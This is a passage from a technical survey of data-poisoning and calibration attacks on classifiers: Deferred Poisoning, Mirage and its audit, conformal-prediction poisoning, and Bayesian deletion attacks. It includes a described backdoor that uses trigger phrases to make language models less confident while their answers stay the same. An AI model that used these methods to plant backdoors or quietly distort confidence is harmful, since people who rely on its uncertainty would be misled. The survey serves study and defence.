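The last three columns show disturbance sizes, not accuracies. FGSM needed a disturbance of 0.74% of the input's size to change the clean model's label, but only 0.48% to change the poisoned model's.

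Poisoning kept overall accuracy within one point of the clean model's on Tiny-ImageNet but lowered it by 4 to 14 points on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. *Deferred Poisoning* describes the clean and poisoned models' accuracy as almost the same, which is true only on Tiny-ImageNet. Most developers would notice the larger drops if they knew what accuracy to expect from clean data. Robustness to PGD also fell least on Tiny-ImageNet, where the perturbation PGD needed to succeed shrank by 12–16%, compared with 39–58% on the other two datasets. Under DeepFool, however, the perturbation needed on Tiny-ImageNet shrank by about two-thirds.

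Lost accuracy can't explain most of the damage on CIFAR-10. Even if every misclassified image counted as needing no disturbance, VGG16's drop in accuracy would lower the average disturbance needed by about 16%, but the average measured with PGD fell by 47%.

There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The clean CIFAR-10 models are weak. ResNet18 reached 81% accuracy, whereas ordinary training reached 94% in Tao and colleagues' experiments. The tables give one figure per setting and omit the variation between training runs and the accuracy for individual classes. The researchers released their code, but nobody appears to have independently replicated the results.

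### What an ordinary model has left to lose

Poisoning could still make the ordinarily trained networks of Tao and colleagues less robust, even though they scored 0% against PGD without poison. That score means a disturbance of 8/255 is enough to fool the model on every test image. A model that fails at 1/255 would get the same score as one that withstands anything smaller than 7/255.

*Deferred Poisoning* therefore uses much weaker attacks, with a budget of 1/255. Under these attacks, clean CIFAR-10 models still labelled 58–71% of images correctly, depending on the network and the attack, while poisoned models labelled only 14–37% correctly. For ResNet18, FGSM lowered the clean model's accuracy from 81% to 60% and the poisoned model's from 76% to 24%. At 8/255 both models fail anyway, so the poison mainly helps an attacker who has to keep the disturbance very small.

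The PGD attack in this test was probably weaker than it could have been. Models scored higher against it than against FGSM, although PGD's several steps, if well chosen, should do at least as much harm as FGSM's single step. Better attack settings might lower the scores of both the clean and the poisoned models.

Curvature also matters when nobody is attacking the finished model. If random noise with standard deviation $s$ disturbs each input value independently, the slope term averages to zero, and the expected rise in loss is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}s^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$, where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures along all features. Noise can do damage without being aimed in the worst direction, because it moves the input a little in every direction. The researchers added four kinds of simulated noise to CIFAR-10 test images and measured accuracy. Again, each cell gives the clean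 model's result first.

| Network | No noise | Gaussian | Poisson | Speckle | Rayleigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 89% → 75% | 80% → 45% | 71% → 47% | 72% → 48% | 82% → 44% |
| ResNet18 | 81% → 76% | 60% → 41% | 63% → 49% | 62% → 41% | 66% → 43% |
| ResNet50 | 78% → 73% | 63% → 37% | 61% → 50% | 65% → 38% | 68% → 42% |

Part of each accuracy gap between the clean and poisoned models was already there without noise. Gaussian noise lowered the clean VGG16 model's accuracy by 9 points and the poisoned one's by 30, an extra loss of 21 points. Across the table, this extra loss ranges from 6 to 24 points. This is good evidence that the poisoned models are more fragile in general, and not just against perturbations an attacker searches for. *Deferred Poisoning* also warns of fog, rain and changing light, but the experiments don't include them. They also don't test noise on Tiny-ImageNet,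 the one dataset where the poisoned models kept their clean accuracy.

### Altering only part of the data

The main experiments altered every training image. In a further test with VGG16 on CIFAR-10, *Deferred Poisoning* varied the share of altered images:

| Share altered | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89% | 1.86 | 0.94 | 1.19 |
| 20% | 88% | 2.53 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
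| 40% | 87% | 1.35 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 60% | 86% | 1.06 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 80% | 83% | 1.08 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 75% | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Altering 20% of the images does no consistent damage. The FGSM figure rises by a third, which suggests that it varies a lot between training runs. Altering 40% lowers accuracy by two points and reduces the disturbance needed by 24% under PGD and 39% under DeepFool. This comes closer to preserving accuracy than altering the whole dataset, which lowers accuracy by 14 points, but 40% is still a large share for an outsider to control.

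### Defences

Masking parts of the training images, adding noise, removing colour, compressing the images as JPEGs and starting from a pretrained network all did little to counter the poisoning. In these tests on CIFAR-10, the average disturbance that PGD needed to fool the models stayed between 0.49% and 0.64%, compared with 0.94–1.48% for clean models.

The table shows the other defences for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

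| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data, no defence | 81% | 1.01 | 1.24 |
| Poisoned data, no defence | 76% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 79% | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Adversarial training | 79% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Randomized smoothing | 75% | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| TRADES | 78% | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Penalty on input curvature | 71% | 1.31 | 1.54 |

Sharpness-aware minimization looks for parameters at which the loss is flat, so that small changes to them raise it only slightly. The method barely helped here, probably because the poison affects curvature with respect to the input instead. The two kinds of curvature can change separately. When Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the largest curvature with respect to the input rose substantially, while the largest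 with respect to the parameters hardly rose.

Adversarial training recovered about half of the lost robustness to PGD, but this result is hard to interpret because *Deferred Poisoning* doesn't report adversarial training on clean data. When Tao and colleagues trained adversarially on clean CIFAR-10 images, half the test images withstood PGD at 8/255, which implies that the average disturbance needed to fool the model was at least 1.6%. The average in *Deferred Poisoning* was 0.78%, but part of the shortfall may come from a milder form of adversarial training rather than the poison.

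The most effective defence penalises the input curvature that the attack tries to raise. With ResNet18, it gave more robustness than ordinary training on clean data, but accuracy was ten points lower. With VGG16, it also restored robustness under PGD and DeepFool, and it raised accuracy from 75% without a defence to 80%, still below the clean model's 89%. Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* found that a stronger penalty on the slope of the loss with respect to the input always reduced test accuracy in its experiments with deep networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

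### Fragility from other kinds of poisoning

Backdoors can also change curvature. Granziol and Flynn reason that if a small trigger causes a large rise in loss, the slope or the curvature in the trigger's direction must be large. When the slope is near zero, a trigger of length $s$ that raises the loss by $\Delta\ell$ requires a curvature of about $2\Delta\ell/s^2$. They propose detecting backdoors by looking for unusually large input curvature.

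*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* shows that this check can fail, because a backdoored model can have normal curvature. In one type of kernel model, the curvature that a backdoor adds at a triggered input is proportional to $r^2$, where $r$ is the distance between that input and the poisoned training examples. Halving $r$ cuts the added curvature to a quarter, while the backdoor keeps nearly all its effect.

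*Deferred Poisoning* compares its attack with five ways of planting a backdoor in VGG16 on CIFAR-10. One of them, from He et al. (2024), *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, is designed to keep working when the victim's network or random starting point differs from the attacker's. *Deferred Poisoning* concludes that backdoors don't make models more vulnerable to ordinary disturbances, but its figures show that they did similar damage to the deferred poison, on a smaller scale. The disturbance PGD needed to fool the model fell from 0.94% to between 0.76% and 0.85%, and the disturbance DeepFool needed fell from 1.19% to between 0.64% and 1.01%. Clean accuracy dropped by 2 to 6 points, compared with 14 for the deferred poison. An attacker who only wants to plant a backdoor may therefore also make the model somewhat more fragile on inputs without the trigger.

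## Calibration: changing confidence while labels stay the same

Attacks on robustness often reduce accuracy somewhat. Confidence is easier to change without affecting accuracy, because multiplying a model's logits by a positive number doesn't change any of its predicted labels.

Wrong confidence does harm when people rely on it. A hospital might accept a model's confident diagnoses and send the other scans to a physician. If the model is overconfident, no physician checks some of its wrong diagnoses. If it is underconfident, physicians spend time on scans that the model had already classified correctly.

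### Measuring calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its predictions with confidence $q$ are right a share $q$ of the time, for every $q$:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\hat{y}(x) = y \mid \hat{p}(x) = q\big) = q, \qquad \hat{p}(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$$

A test set rarely contains many predictions with exactly the same confidence, so researchers group the predictions by confidence into bins, often 15 of equal width. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the average confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is calibrated, below it if the model is overconfident, and above it if the model is underconfident.

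The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. With $N$ predictions in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here is an example with 100 predictions in two bins:

| Predictions | Average confidence | Number right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
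|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60% | 28 | 70% | −10 points |
| 60 | 90% | 48 | 80% | +10 points |

The ECE is $0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 10 = 10$ points. Over all 100 predictions, however, mean confidence is 78% and accuracy is 76%, a gap of only 2 points, because the underconfident bin's error offsets most of the overconfident bin's error. The overall gap never exceeds the ECE, and the two are equal in size when every bin errs in the same direction.

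The overall gap therefore shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident on average, but it can miss large errors. ECE includes those errors without their direction, so a model that is 7 points overconfident in every bin has the same ECE as one that is 7 points underconfident in every bin.

ECE can also miss errors that cancel within a bin. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to two equally large groups of patients and is right about everyone in one group and 60% of the other. The bin's accuracy is 80%, so it adds nothing to the ECE.

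### Temperature scaling and the calibration slice

Developers often correct a model's confidence after training by temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number $T > 0$:

$$p_k(x; T) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)/T}}$$

With logits of 3, 1 and 0, the confidence is 84% at $T = 1$, 63% at $T = 2$ and 98% at $T = 0.5$, but the predicted label stays the same. Developers choose $T$ using a separate labelled sample, the calibration slice. They pick the value that gives the correct labels the highest probability, or the one with the lowest calibration error.

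An attacker who tampers only with the labels in this slice can change $T$ and nothing else. Accuracy on every class stays exactly the same, so the attack preserves accuracy even under the strict definition, which sets the tolerance to zero.

Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, a doctoral thesis, studied what happens when labels in the slice are wrong by accident. Suppose the model's true accuracy in a bin is $A$, and each label has a probability $\epsilon$ of being replaced by one of the other $K-1$ classes at random. A right prediction still matches its label if the label is intact, and a wrong prediction occasionally matches a wrong label by chance. The apparent accuracy is

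$$\tilde{A} \approx (1-\epsilon)A + \frac{\epsilon}{K-1}(1-A)$$

Suppose a ten-class model has a true accuracy of 90%, but 20% of the labels used for temperature scaling are wrong. The model then appears to be right only about 72% of the time. Temperature scaling lowers its confidence to about 72%, which is 18 points below its true accuracy.

Penso tested this on chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and images of colon tissue, using networks trained on clean labels. The table shows the adaptive ECE for one type of network, ResNet-50. Adaptive ECE is a variant of ECE in which every bin holds the same number of predictions.

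| Images | Accuracy | Error before scaling | After scaling, clean slice | After scaling, 20% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 65.8% | 4.6 | 1.6 | 11.8 |
| Skin lesions | 91.1% | 3.5 | 2.0 | 18.8 |
| Colon tissue | 86.0% | 11.5 | 2.2 | 13.0 |

In all three cases, calibrating with the noisy slice was worse than not calibrating. The formula explains the size of the damage fairly well. For the skin lesions, which fall into seven classes, it predicts an error of about 18 points.

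A developer who knows $\epsilon$ can solve the formula for $A$ and calibrate against $A$ instead. This reduced the error on skin lesions to 3.0 points. Penso extends the method to noise that affects some classes more than others, but it still assumes that label errors within a class are independent of the model's predictions.

An attacker can break that assumption. On a calibration set of 1,000 examples, a model with 90% accuracy makes 100 errors. If an attacker who knows the model's predictions relabels 80 of those errors to match them, the model appears to be 98% accurate, and calibration leaves it about 8 points overconfident. Penso's experiments cover only accidental noise, so this example is only a calculation.

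### Wrong labels in the training data

Wrong labels can also lower confidence during training. Suppose that for some kind of input a share $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong, and that there are two classes. If the model gives the correct class probability $p$, its average cross-entropy loss is

$$-(1-\epsilon)\log p - \epsilon\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 1-\epsilon$. With 20% wrong labels, a model that fits the data perfectly in this sense predicts the correct class with 80% confidence. The predicted label changes only when wrong labels outnumber correct ones, so confidence can fall well before accuracy does.

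Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured this in Laya, a text classifier with about 395 million parameters. Laya takes a message and a question with fixed options, such as which department should handle a customer's ticket, and gives each option a probability. Khan and Misri replaced some of the labels in a set of 2,818 examples written by a language model, then fine-tuned Laya on the set. They tested it on 1,065 other examples with unaltered labels.

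| Training labels replaced | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 93.5% | +6.6 | 7.0 |
| 10%, at random | 86.7% | 82.1% | −4.6 | 6.4 |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% | 71.2% | −12.3 | 13.1 |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% | 53.8% | −24.3 | 24.4 |
| 20%, by a similar option | 79.4% | 72.2% | −7.2 | 8.9 |

Mean confidence fell by roughly one point for every 1% of labels replaced, much as the two-class calculation predicts. Accuracy fell far more slowly.

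The ECE of the model trained with 10% noise looks normal, and is even slightly better than the clean model's. But the clean model was overconfident by 6.6 points, and the noisy one was underconfident by 4.6. As noise increases, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks to zero and then grows in the other direction, but ECE measures only its size. If the gap changed linearly between the two results, it would reach zero at about 6% noise, where the wrong labels would seem to have improved the model's calibration. A developer who monitored ECE alone would miss an 11-point drop in mean confidence.

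Only the run with 10% noise came close to preserving accuracy. Its measured loss was 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 1.7 to a gain of 1.4, so it may not meet a one-point tolerance. Replacing labels with similar options, which teaches the model a consistent mistake, lowered mean confidence about as much as random replacement at the same rate but reduced accuracy more than twice as much. Random errors therefore seem to work better for damaging calibration without being noticed.

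These results come from label noise that nobody optimised to damage calibration, and each noisy setting had only one run. Laya's training program also sets aside about a tenth of the examples as its calibration slice. That slice contained the same share of wrong labels as the rest, so part of the underconfidence may have come from a wrong temperature.

Another of Penso's experiments helps separate the two causes. Penso trained networks with 20% wrong labels, using a method designed to tolerate label noise, and then calibrated them with either a clean slice or an equally noisy one. Accuracy was about one point lower than with clean training labels. On colon tissue, the calibration error was 1.7 points with the clean slice and 12.3 with the noisy one; on skin lesions, it was 3.6 and 19.1. In those experiments, nearly all the damage came from the slice. Noisy training labels might do more damage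 under ordinary training, which does nothing to counteract them.

Miscalibration also arises without any wrong data, so a developer who finds it has little reason to suspect poisoning in particular. When Khan and Misri trained on 143 correctly labelled examples, repeating them 54 times instead of 4 raised ECE from 6.7 to 20.6 points, while accuracy rose by a statistically insignificant 1.9 points. Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026), in *Understanding Clipping in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, studied a memory-saving way to fine-tune language models. Limiting the influence of each training example raised accuracy on one task from 80.9% to about 83% but also made predictions overconfident.

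### A backdoor that lowers a language model's confidence

In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor that lowers a language model's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions without changing the answers. The trigger can be a short inserted phrase, a small change of wording or a prompt rewritten in Shakespearean style.

The attackers first record the model's own answer to each question. They then fine-tune the model on a mixture of ordinary questions and questions with the signal, in equal numbers, to minimise

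$$\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, P(\text{question with signal})\big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}}$$

Here $P$ is the model's distribution over the options and $U$ is the uniform distribution over them. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The second term trains the model to keep its original answers, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. With six options, the target is about 17% for each. The original answer's probability has to stay slightly higher than the others, because an exact tie would leave no top answer.

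The fine-tuning data was 2,000 questions, 500 from each of four datasets. On a fifth dataset, the inserted phrase succeeded on every question with Qwen2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, and on 97.2% with Yi-34B. For Qwen2-7B, the success rate levelled off about halfway through the first pass over the data.

"Success" is a weak criterion here because it only requires the signal to raise the entropy of the answer distribution, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. A drop in confidence from 99% to 98% could count. Zeng and colleagues also checked whether a second measure of uncertainty increased and reported the lower of the two success rates, but neither rate measures how far confidence fell. They report that the model's accuracy on ordinary questions was unaffected and that the signal did not change its top answers. However, they present accuracy in charts, so the result is hard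 to check against a tolerance of one point.

The backdoor usually kept working when the task changed. When the prompt asked the model to reason step by step, the success rate fell to 76.8% for Mistral and stayed at 100% for the other three. On medical exam questions with four options, the rate was 57.2% for Mistral and high for the others. Zeng and colleagues tested defences on Mistral, with little effect. Further fine-tuning on 2,000 clean questions left the success rate at 100%, and deleting suspicious words from the prompt left it at 98%. Removing the 20% of parameters closest to zero lowered it to 76.8%.

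All four models date from 2023 or 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. The results don't show whether the backdoor would work as well on newer models, particularly those that reason at length before answering. They also cover only multiple-choice questions. Zeng and colleagues explain that there is no settled definition of how uncertain a model should be when it writes free-form text.

This attack also involves more than data poisoning, because the attacker writes the fine-tuning loss. If a victim used an ordinary loss to train on poisoned data, with contradictory answers to questions containing the signal, the probabilities might shift in the same direction, but the experiments didn't test that.

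### Uncertainty as a pretext for refusing service

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) considers an institution that tampers with its own model, whereas the backdoor's victim is someone who uses a tampered model. Many systems abstain when the model's confidence is below a threshold. A lender could exploit this by making its model artificially unsure about applicants it wants to avoid, then sending them through a slow manual review instead of rejecting them openly.

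Rabanser and colleagues prove a lemma stating that suitable networks exist. Take any feed-forward network $f$ and a region $S$ defined by lower and upper limits on chosen features, such as age and credit score. For any vector $c$ of non-negative numbers, someone can construct a network $f'$ with logits

$$f'(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) + c & \text{if } x \in S \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

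Suppose an applicant in the region has logits of 3, 1 and 0, and $c$ is (0, 1.5, 2.5). The new logits are 3, 2.5 and 2.5, so the label stays the same and confidence drops from 84% to 45%. The lemma doesn't guarantee that every label inside the region stays the same. An applicant with logits of 1.2, 1 and 0 gets new logits of 1.2, 2.5 and 2.5, so the label changes.

In practice, Rabanser and colleagues use a training method called Mirage, which protects the labels more directly. It uses the ordinary loss outside the region, but inside it pulls the output towards a distribution that gives the correct label a probability of $\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)/K$ and each other label $(1-\varepsilon)/K$. With 20 classes and $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the correct label gets 19% and every other label about 4%.

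They fine-tuned calibrated models with Mirage on five datasets, four of them drawn from real data:

| Task and targeted region | Share of data | Accuracy | Accuracy in the region | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 in 20 broad classes: willow trees | 1.0% | 83.98% → 83.92% | 91.98% → 92.15% | 6.6 → 18.2 |
| Age from photographs: white men | 22.9% | 56.91% → 56.98% | 61.68% → 61.75% | 6.7 → 17.3 |
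| Loan repayment: under 35, low credit score, home improvement loan | 2.2% | 91.71% → 91.78% | 93.61% → 93.73% | 0.9 → 2.9 |
| Income: married, in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.02% → 84.93% | 76.32% → 76.25% | 1.1 → 2.3 |

Accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points everywhere, including inside the targeted regions, so an audit based on accuracy would not detect the attack. Few attacks on properties other than accuracy preserve it this well.

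The reported ECE rise for willows is almost 12 points, which is puzzling because changing the confidence of 1% of the predictions can change ECE by at most 2 points. Each prediction can affect only the bin it leaves and the bin it enters. Unless the evaluation data contained many more willows than the table implies, most of the rise must come from other images, whose confidence the fine-tuning also changed. A more careful attacker might avoid that side effect and be harder to detect with a single overall score.

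The proposed audit, Confidential Guardian, therefore checks each bin separately. In the bin where Mirage placed the willows, confidence and accuracy differed by 58 points. For loans and income, the gaps were only 11 and 9 points.

In the version for a distrustful auditor, the auditor supplies a labelled reference dataset. The provider commits cryptographically to one model, computes its confidence on each example and sorts the results into bins. A zero-knowledge proof then prevents the provider from substituting made-up confidences, and shows whether the gap between average confidence and accuracy is below a public limit in every bin, without revealing anything else to the auditor.

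The audit works only if the reference data includes enough people from the targeted region. Rabanser and colleagues found that detection became less reliable as they removed such examples. A larger $\varepsilon$ also makes the attack harder to detect, though it leaves less difference between the targeted applicants and everyone else. Failing the audit does not prove bad intent, because models become miscalibrated for many innocent reasons. The proof is also slow for large networks. It takes less than a second per example for the loan and income models but an estimated 333 seconds per photograph for the age model, or almost four days for 1,000 photographs.

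### Attacks on finished models

An attacker can also disturb the inputs instead of changing the model or its temperature. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) search for small changes to an image that move the model's confidence as far as possible without changing the predicted label. An underconfidence attack narrows the top class's lead, and an overconfidence attack widens it. A maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence where the model is right and raises it where the model is wrong.

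With $K$ classes, confidence can't fall below $1/K$. If the model's accuracy is $a$, a perfect maximum miscalibration attack produces an error of $1 - 1/K$ on the correct predictions and 1 on the rest:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = a\left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right) + (1-a) = 1 - \tfrac{a}{K}$$

The table shows results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101, a dataset of object photographs. The attacker could see only the model's outputs.

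| Attack | CIFAR-100: mean confidence | CIFAR-100: ECE | Caltech-101: mean confidence | Caltech-101: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 5.2 | 93.6% | 3.5 |
| Underconfidence | 46.5% | 54.0 | 60.5% | 36.1 |
| Overconfidence | 99.6% | 12.4 | 99.2% | 2.8 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 50.2% | 60.6 | 61.8% | 39.7 |

The attack was designed to leave accuracy unchanged, and it stayed at 88.1% on CIFAR-100 and 96.6% on Caltech-101. Overconfidence attacks do little measurable damage to accurate models, whose confidence has little room to rise. On Caltech-101 the attack even lowered ECE, because it turned a model that was 3.0 points underconfident into one that was 2.6 points overconfident. The same change of sign hid the label noise in Laya.

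Tools for detecting ordinary adversarial examples worked less well against these attacks. On CIFAR-100, one detector scored 100 at separating the original attack's images from clean ones, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. It scored 70.5 against the underconfidence version and 52.3 against the overconfidence version.

*The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends these attacks to graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as accounts in a payment system, partly by their links. The attacker adds or removes links to a chosen node after the model has been trained and calibrated. This is a test-time attack because the model's parameters and calibration stay fixed, though it may look like poisoning because the attacker changes the same graph the model learned from.

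With temperature scaling, the underconfidence attack raised ECE from 4.5 to 8.9 points on Cora and from 5.5 to 13.5 on PubMed, both networks of scientific papers. The attacker had full access to the model. Dang and colleagues recommend calibration methods that use the graph's structure, one of which held up much better in their tests.

They also derive limits on the damage. If a perfect underconfidence attack lowers every confidence to $1/K$, ECE equals the accuracy minus $1/K$, so the attack can do more damage to more accurate models. They claim the same for overconfidence attacks, using an ECE averaged over classes, but that part of the theorem is wrong. A model that is always right and 100% confident is perfectly calibrated, but their formula gives it an error of $1 - 1/K$ because it counts correct predictions of other classes as errors.

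### How much data alone can do

There is very little evidence for calibration attacks that alter only training data. None of the experiments above optimises a training set to raise calibration error on ordinary test inputs while the victim trains as usual. The closest is Khan and Misri's run with 10% random label noise, which was not an attack and also corrupted the calibration slice. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that flipped labels or noisy features could imitate Mirage, but they expect these changes to be harder to tune and to risk lowering accuracy.

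An earlier attack, published in 2023 by Huimin Zeng and others, works through training data alone. Obadinma and colleagues say it leaves the training labels intact but makes a model highly confident about chosen inputs unlike anything in its training data. According to Dang and colleagues, it preserves accuracy on data similar to the training set. But its targets lie outside the classes the model was trained on, so it doesn't show that poisoning can miscalibrate ordinary predictions. Lorenz and colleagues' backdoor can also work through poisoned data alone, but it makes certification fail instead of lowering confidence.

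An attacker who only poisons the training data, unlike Mirage's operator, does not control the final model, so a victim with clean calibration data can undo any uniform scaling of the logits. If the poison triples every logit, temperature scaling with a $T$ three times as large restores the original confidence exactly. The damage survives this correction only if it differs between inputs. For example, if the poison triples the logits for half of the inputs and divides them by three for the rest, no single temperature can correct both groups. A convincing test of data-only poisoning would therefore measure calibration separately for different groups of inputs, after the victim has rescaled the model with clean data.

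## Other measures of uncertainty: prediction sets, posteriors and outlier scores

Some systems express uncertainty in forms other than a single confidence score. A classifier can return a set of plausible labels, a statistical analysis can return a range of values for an unknown quantity, and an outlier detector can flag an input as unlike the training data. Attackers can distort all of these outputs by poisoning the data.

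### Prediction sets and their threshold

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's output into a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This probability is called the coverage. Like temperature scaling, the method needs a separate labelled sample, called the calibration set. In the simplest version, the score $s(x,y)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to label $y$. The developer computes the score of the correct label for every calibration example and uses these scores to choose a threshold $\tau$. The prediction set for a new input is then

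$$C(x) = \{y : s(x,y) \geq \tau\}$$

Suppose the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 70%, "dog" 25% and the other classes 5% in total. With a threshold of 20%, the prediction set is {cat, dog}, and with 30% it is {cat}.

For 90% coverage with 999 calibration examples, the developer ranks the scores from highest to lowest and uses the 900th as the threshold. If a new example comes from the same source, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 900 in 1,000 chance of reaching the threshold. This argument works for any classifier, but a poor one needs larger sets. With ten classes, a classifier that guesses at random needs nine labels per set on average.

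Suppose an attacker can change 50 of the 999 calibration labels. To reduce coverage, they choose examples whose correct label scores below the threshold and relabel them with the class the classifier prefers. If all 50 new scores exceed the original 850th score, that score becomes the 900th. Coverage falls to about 85%, so the sets miss the correct label 150 times in 1,000 instead of 100. To enlarge the sets, the attacker gives 50 high-scoring examples labels that the classifier considers very unlikely. The threshold then drops to the original 950th score, and coverage rises to about 95%.

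Either way, the classifier does not change, so its accuracy on every class stays the same. This is also true when an attacker tampers with the labels used for temperature scaling.

Random labelling mistakes mostly enlarge prediction sets, because a random wrong label usually has a low score. Deliberate mislabelling can reduce coverage, as Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) found on CIFAR-10 in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*.

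### Restoring coverage with a lower threshold

Their defence assumes that the attacker changed at most $k$ calibration labels. It considers every calibration set that differs from the observed one in at most $k$ labels and uses the lowest threshold any of them gives. The clean set is one of these, so the chosen threshold is never higher than the clean set's threshold, and coverage is at least the guaranteed level.

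In the example with $k = 50$, the defender uses the 950th score instead of the 900th. If the attacker has lowered the threshold, this restores the original 900th score and 90% coverage. If nobody has attacked, coverage is about 95% and the sets are larger than necessary. If the attacker has tried to inflate the sets, the defence makes the problem worse, because the attacker planted the 950th score and the sets may include almost every label.

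The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, with the defender's $k$ equal to the number of labels the attacker changed.

| Labels changed | Ordinary coverage, poisoned | Robust coverage, poisoned | Robust coverage, clean | Robust set size, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 1.41 |
| 1 | 87.2% | 90.0% | 91.6% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 85.9% | 90.1% | 92.3% | 1.62 |

Protection against two changed labels makes the sets about 15% larger. Without the defence, coverage falls by 2.5 percentage points per changed label, which is surprisingly large. Zargarbashi and colleagues give a calibration set size of 100 to 150, and by the ranking argument, the loss at that size should be at most about one percentage point per changed label.

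They also consider an attacker who alters calibration images instead of labels. They limit how far each score can move by averaging it over noisy copies of the image, as in randomized smoothing. If the attacker can alter only three images, each by a straight-line distance of at most 0.25, the prediction sets stay small, with 1.8 labels on average. If the attacker can alter every calibration image by that much, the sets contain the correct label 99.6% of the time, but they give the user very little information because they include 7.3 of the ten labels on average.

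### When the training data is poisoned too

Poisoned training data alone does not break the coverage promise, because the developer sets the threshold after training, using the finished classifier's scores. If poisoning makes the classifier worse, the prediction sets get larger instead. However, Scholten and Günnemann (2024) point out in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* that an attacker who knows the calibration examples could make the classifier perform better on them than on new inputs, which would make the threshold too high for the new inputs.

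Even without that knowledge, an attacker can change the sets for individual inputs while average coverage stays at 90%. Scholten and Günnemann therefore define reliability for each input separately. A prediction set is coverage reliable if no poisoning within a stated limit can remove a label from it, and size reliable if no such poisoning can add one. If the clean data gives {cat, dog}, losing "dog" violates coverage reliability and gaining "deer" violates size reliability. A coverage-reliable set can still lack the correct label, because the set from clean data may lack it too.

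One defence against poisoned calibration data splits the data into parts, computes a prediction set from each part, and keeps the labels that appear in enough of the sets. With 22 parts and a 90% target, a label must appear in at least 18 sets. An attacker who relabels four calibration examples can affect at most four parts, so a label that appears in all 22 sets will be kept. With five relabelled examples, no label is guaranteed to stay. Adding a label that appears in none of the sets is much harder, because the attacker would have to get it into 18 of them.

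The results on CIFAR-10 show the same asymmetry. With 1,000 calibration images, more than 93% of the prediction sets were coverage reliable against four changes, and more than 87% were size reliable even against 15. With this protection, the sets were still small, averaging 0.94 labels (some were empty), and coverage was still 90.2%.

Training data is harder to protect. Scholten and Günnemann split it into 100 parts, train a classifier on each part, and score each label by the share of classifiers that vote for it. Relabelling one training image affects only one classifier, but each classifier learns from about a hundredth of the data. The average set grew to 3.18 labels, and only 34% of the sets were guaranteed to be coverage reliable against four changes. With both defences, the average was 3.41 labels, and 31% of the sets were coverage reliable against three changes to the training data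 and three to the calibration data. These are worst-case guarantees, so a real attack might alter far fewer sets than they allow.

### Bayesian posteriors

A Bayesian analysis describes an unknown quantity, such as the effect of a loan programme on profits, with a probability distribution. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which represents their beliefs before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution. The posterior mean is a common best estimate. The posterior variance measures the remaining uncertainty, and its square root is the posterior standard deviation.

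Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, study an attacker who can only delete or repeat genuine observations. The attacker gives each observation $X_i$ a whole-number weight $w_i$, where 0 deletes it, 1 leaves it alone and 2 includes it twice. The posterior becomes

$$\pi_w(\theta) \propto \pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n p(X_i \mid \theta)^{w_i}$$

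where $\pi(\theta)$ is the prior and $p(X_i \mid \theta)$ is the probability of the observation if the unknown quantity is $\theta$. The attacker specifies a target posterior and looks for the weights that bring the result closest to it within a limited number of changes.

In one experiment, the analyst fits a straight line to 100 simulated points and the attacker targets the uncertainty about its slope. With a weak prior and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior variance of the slope is roughly

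$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sum_i w_i x_i^2}$$

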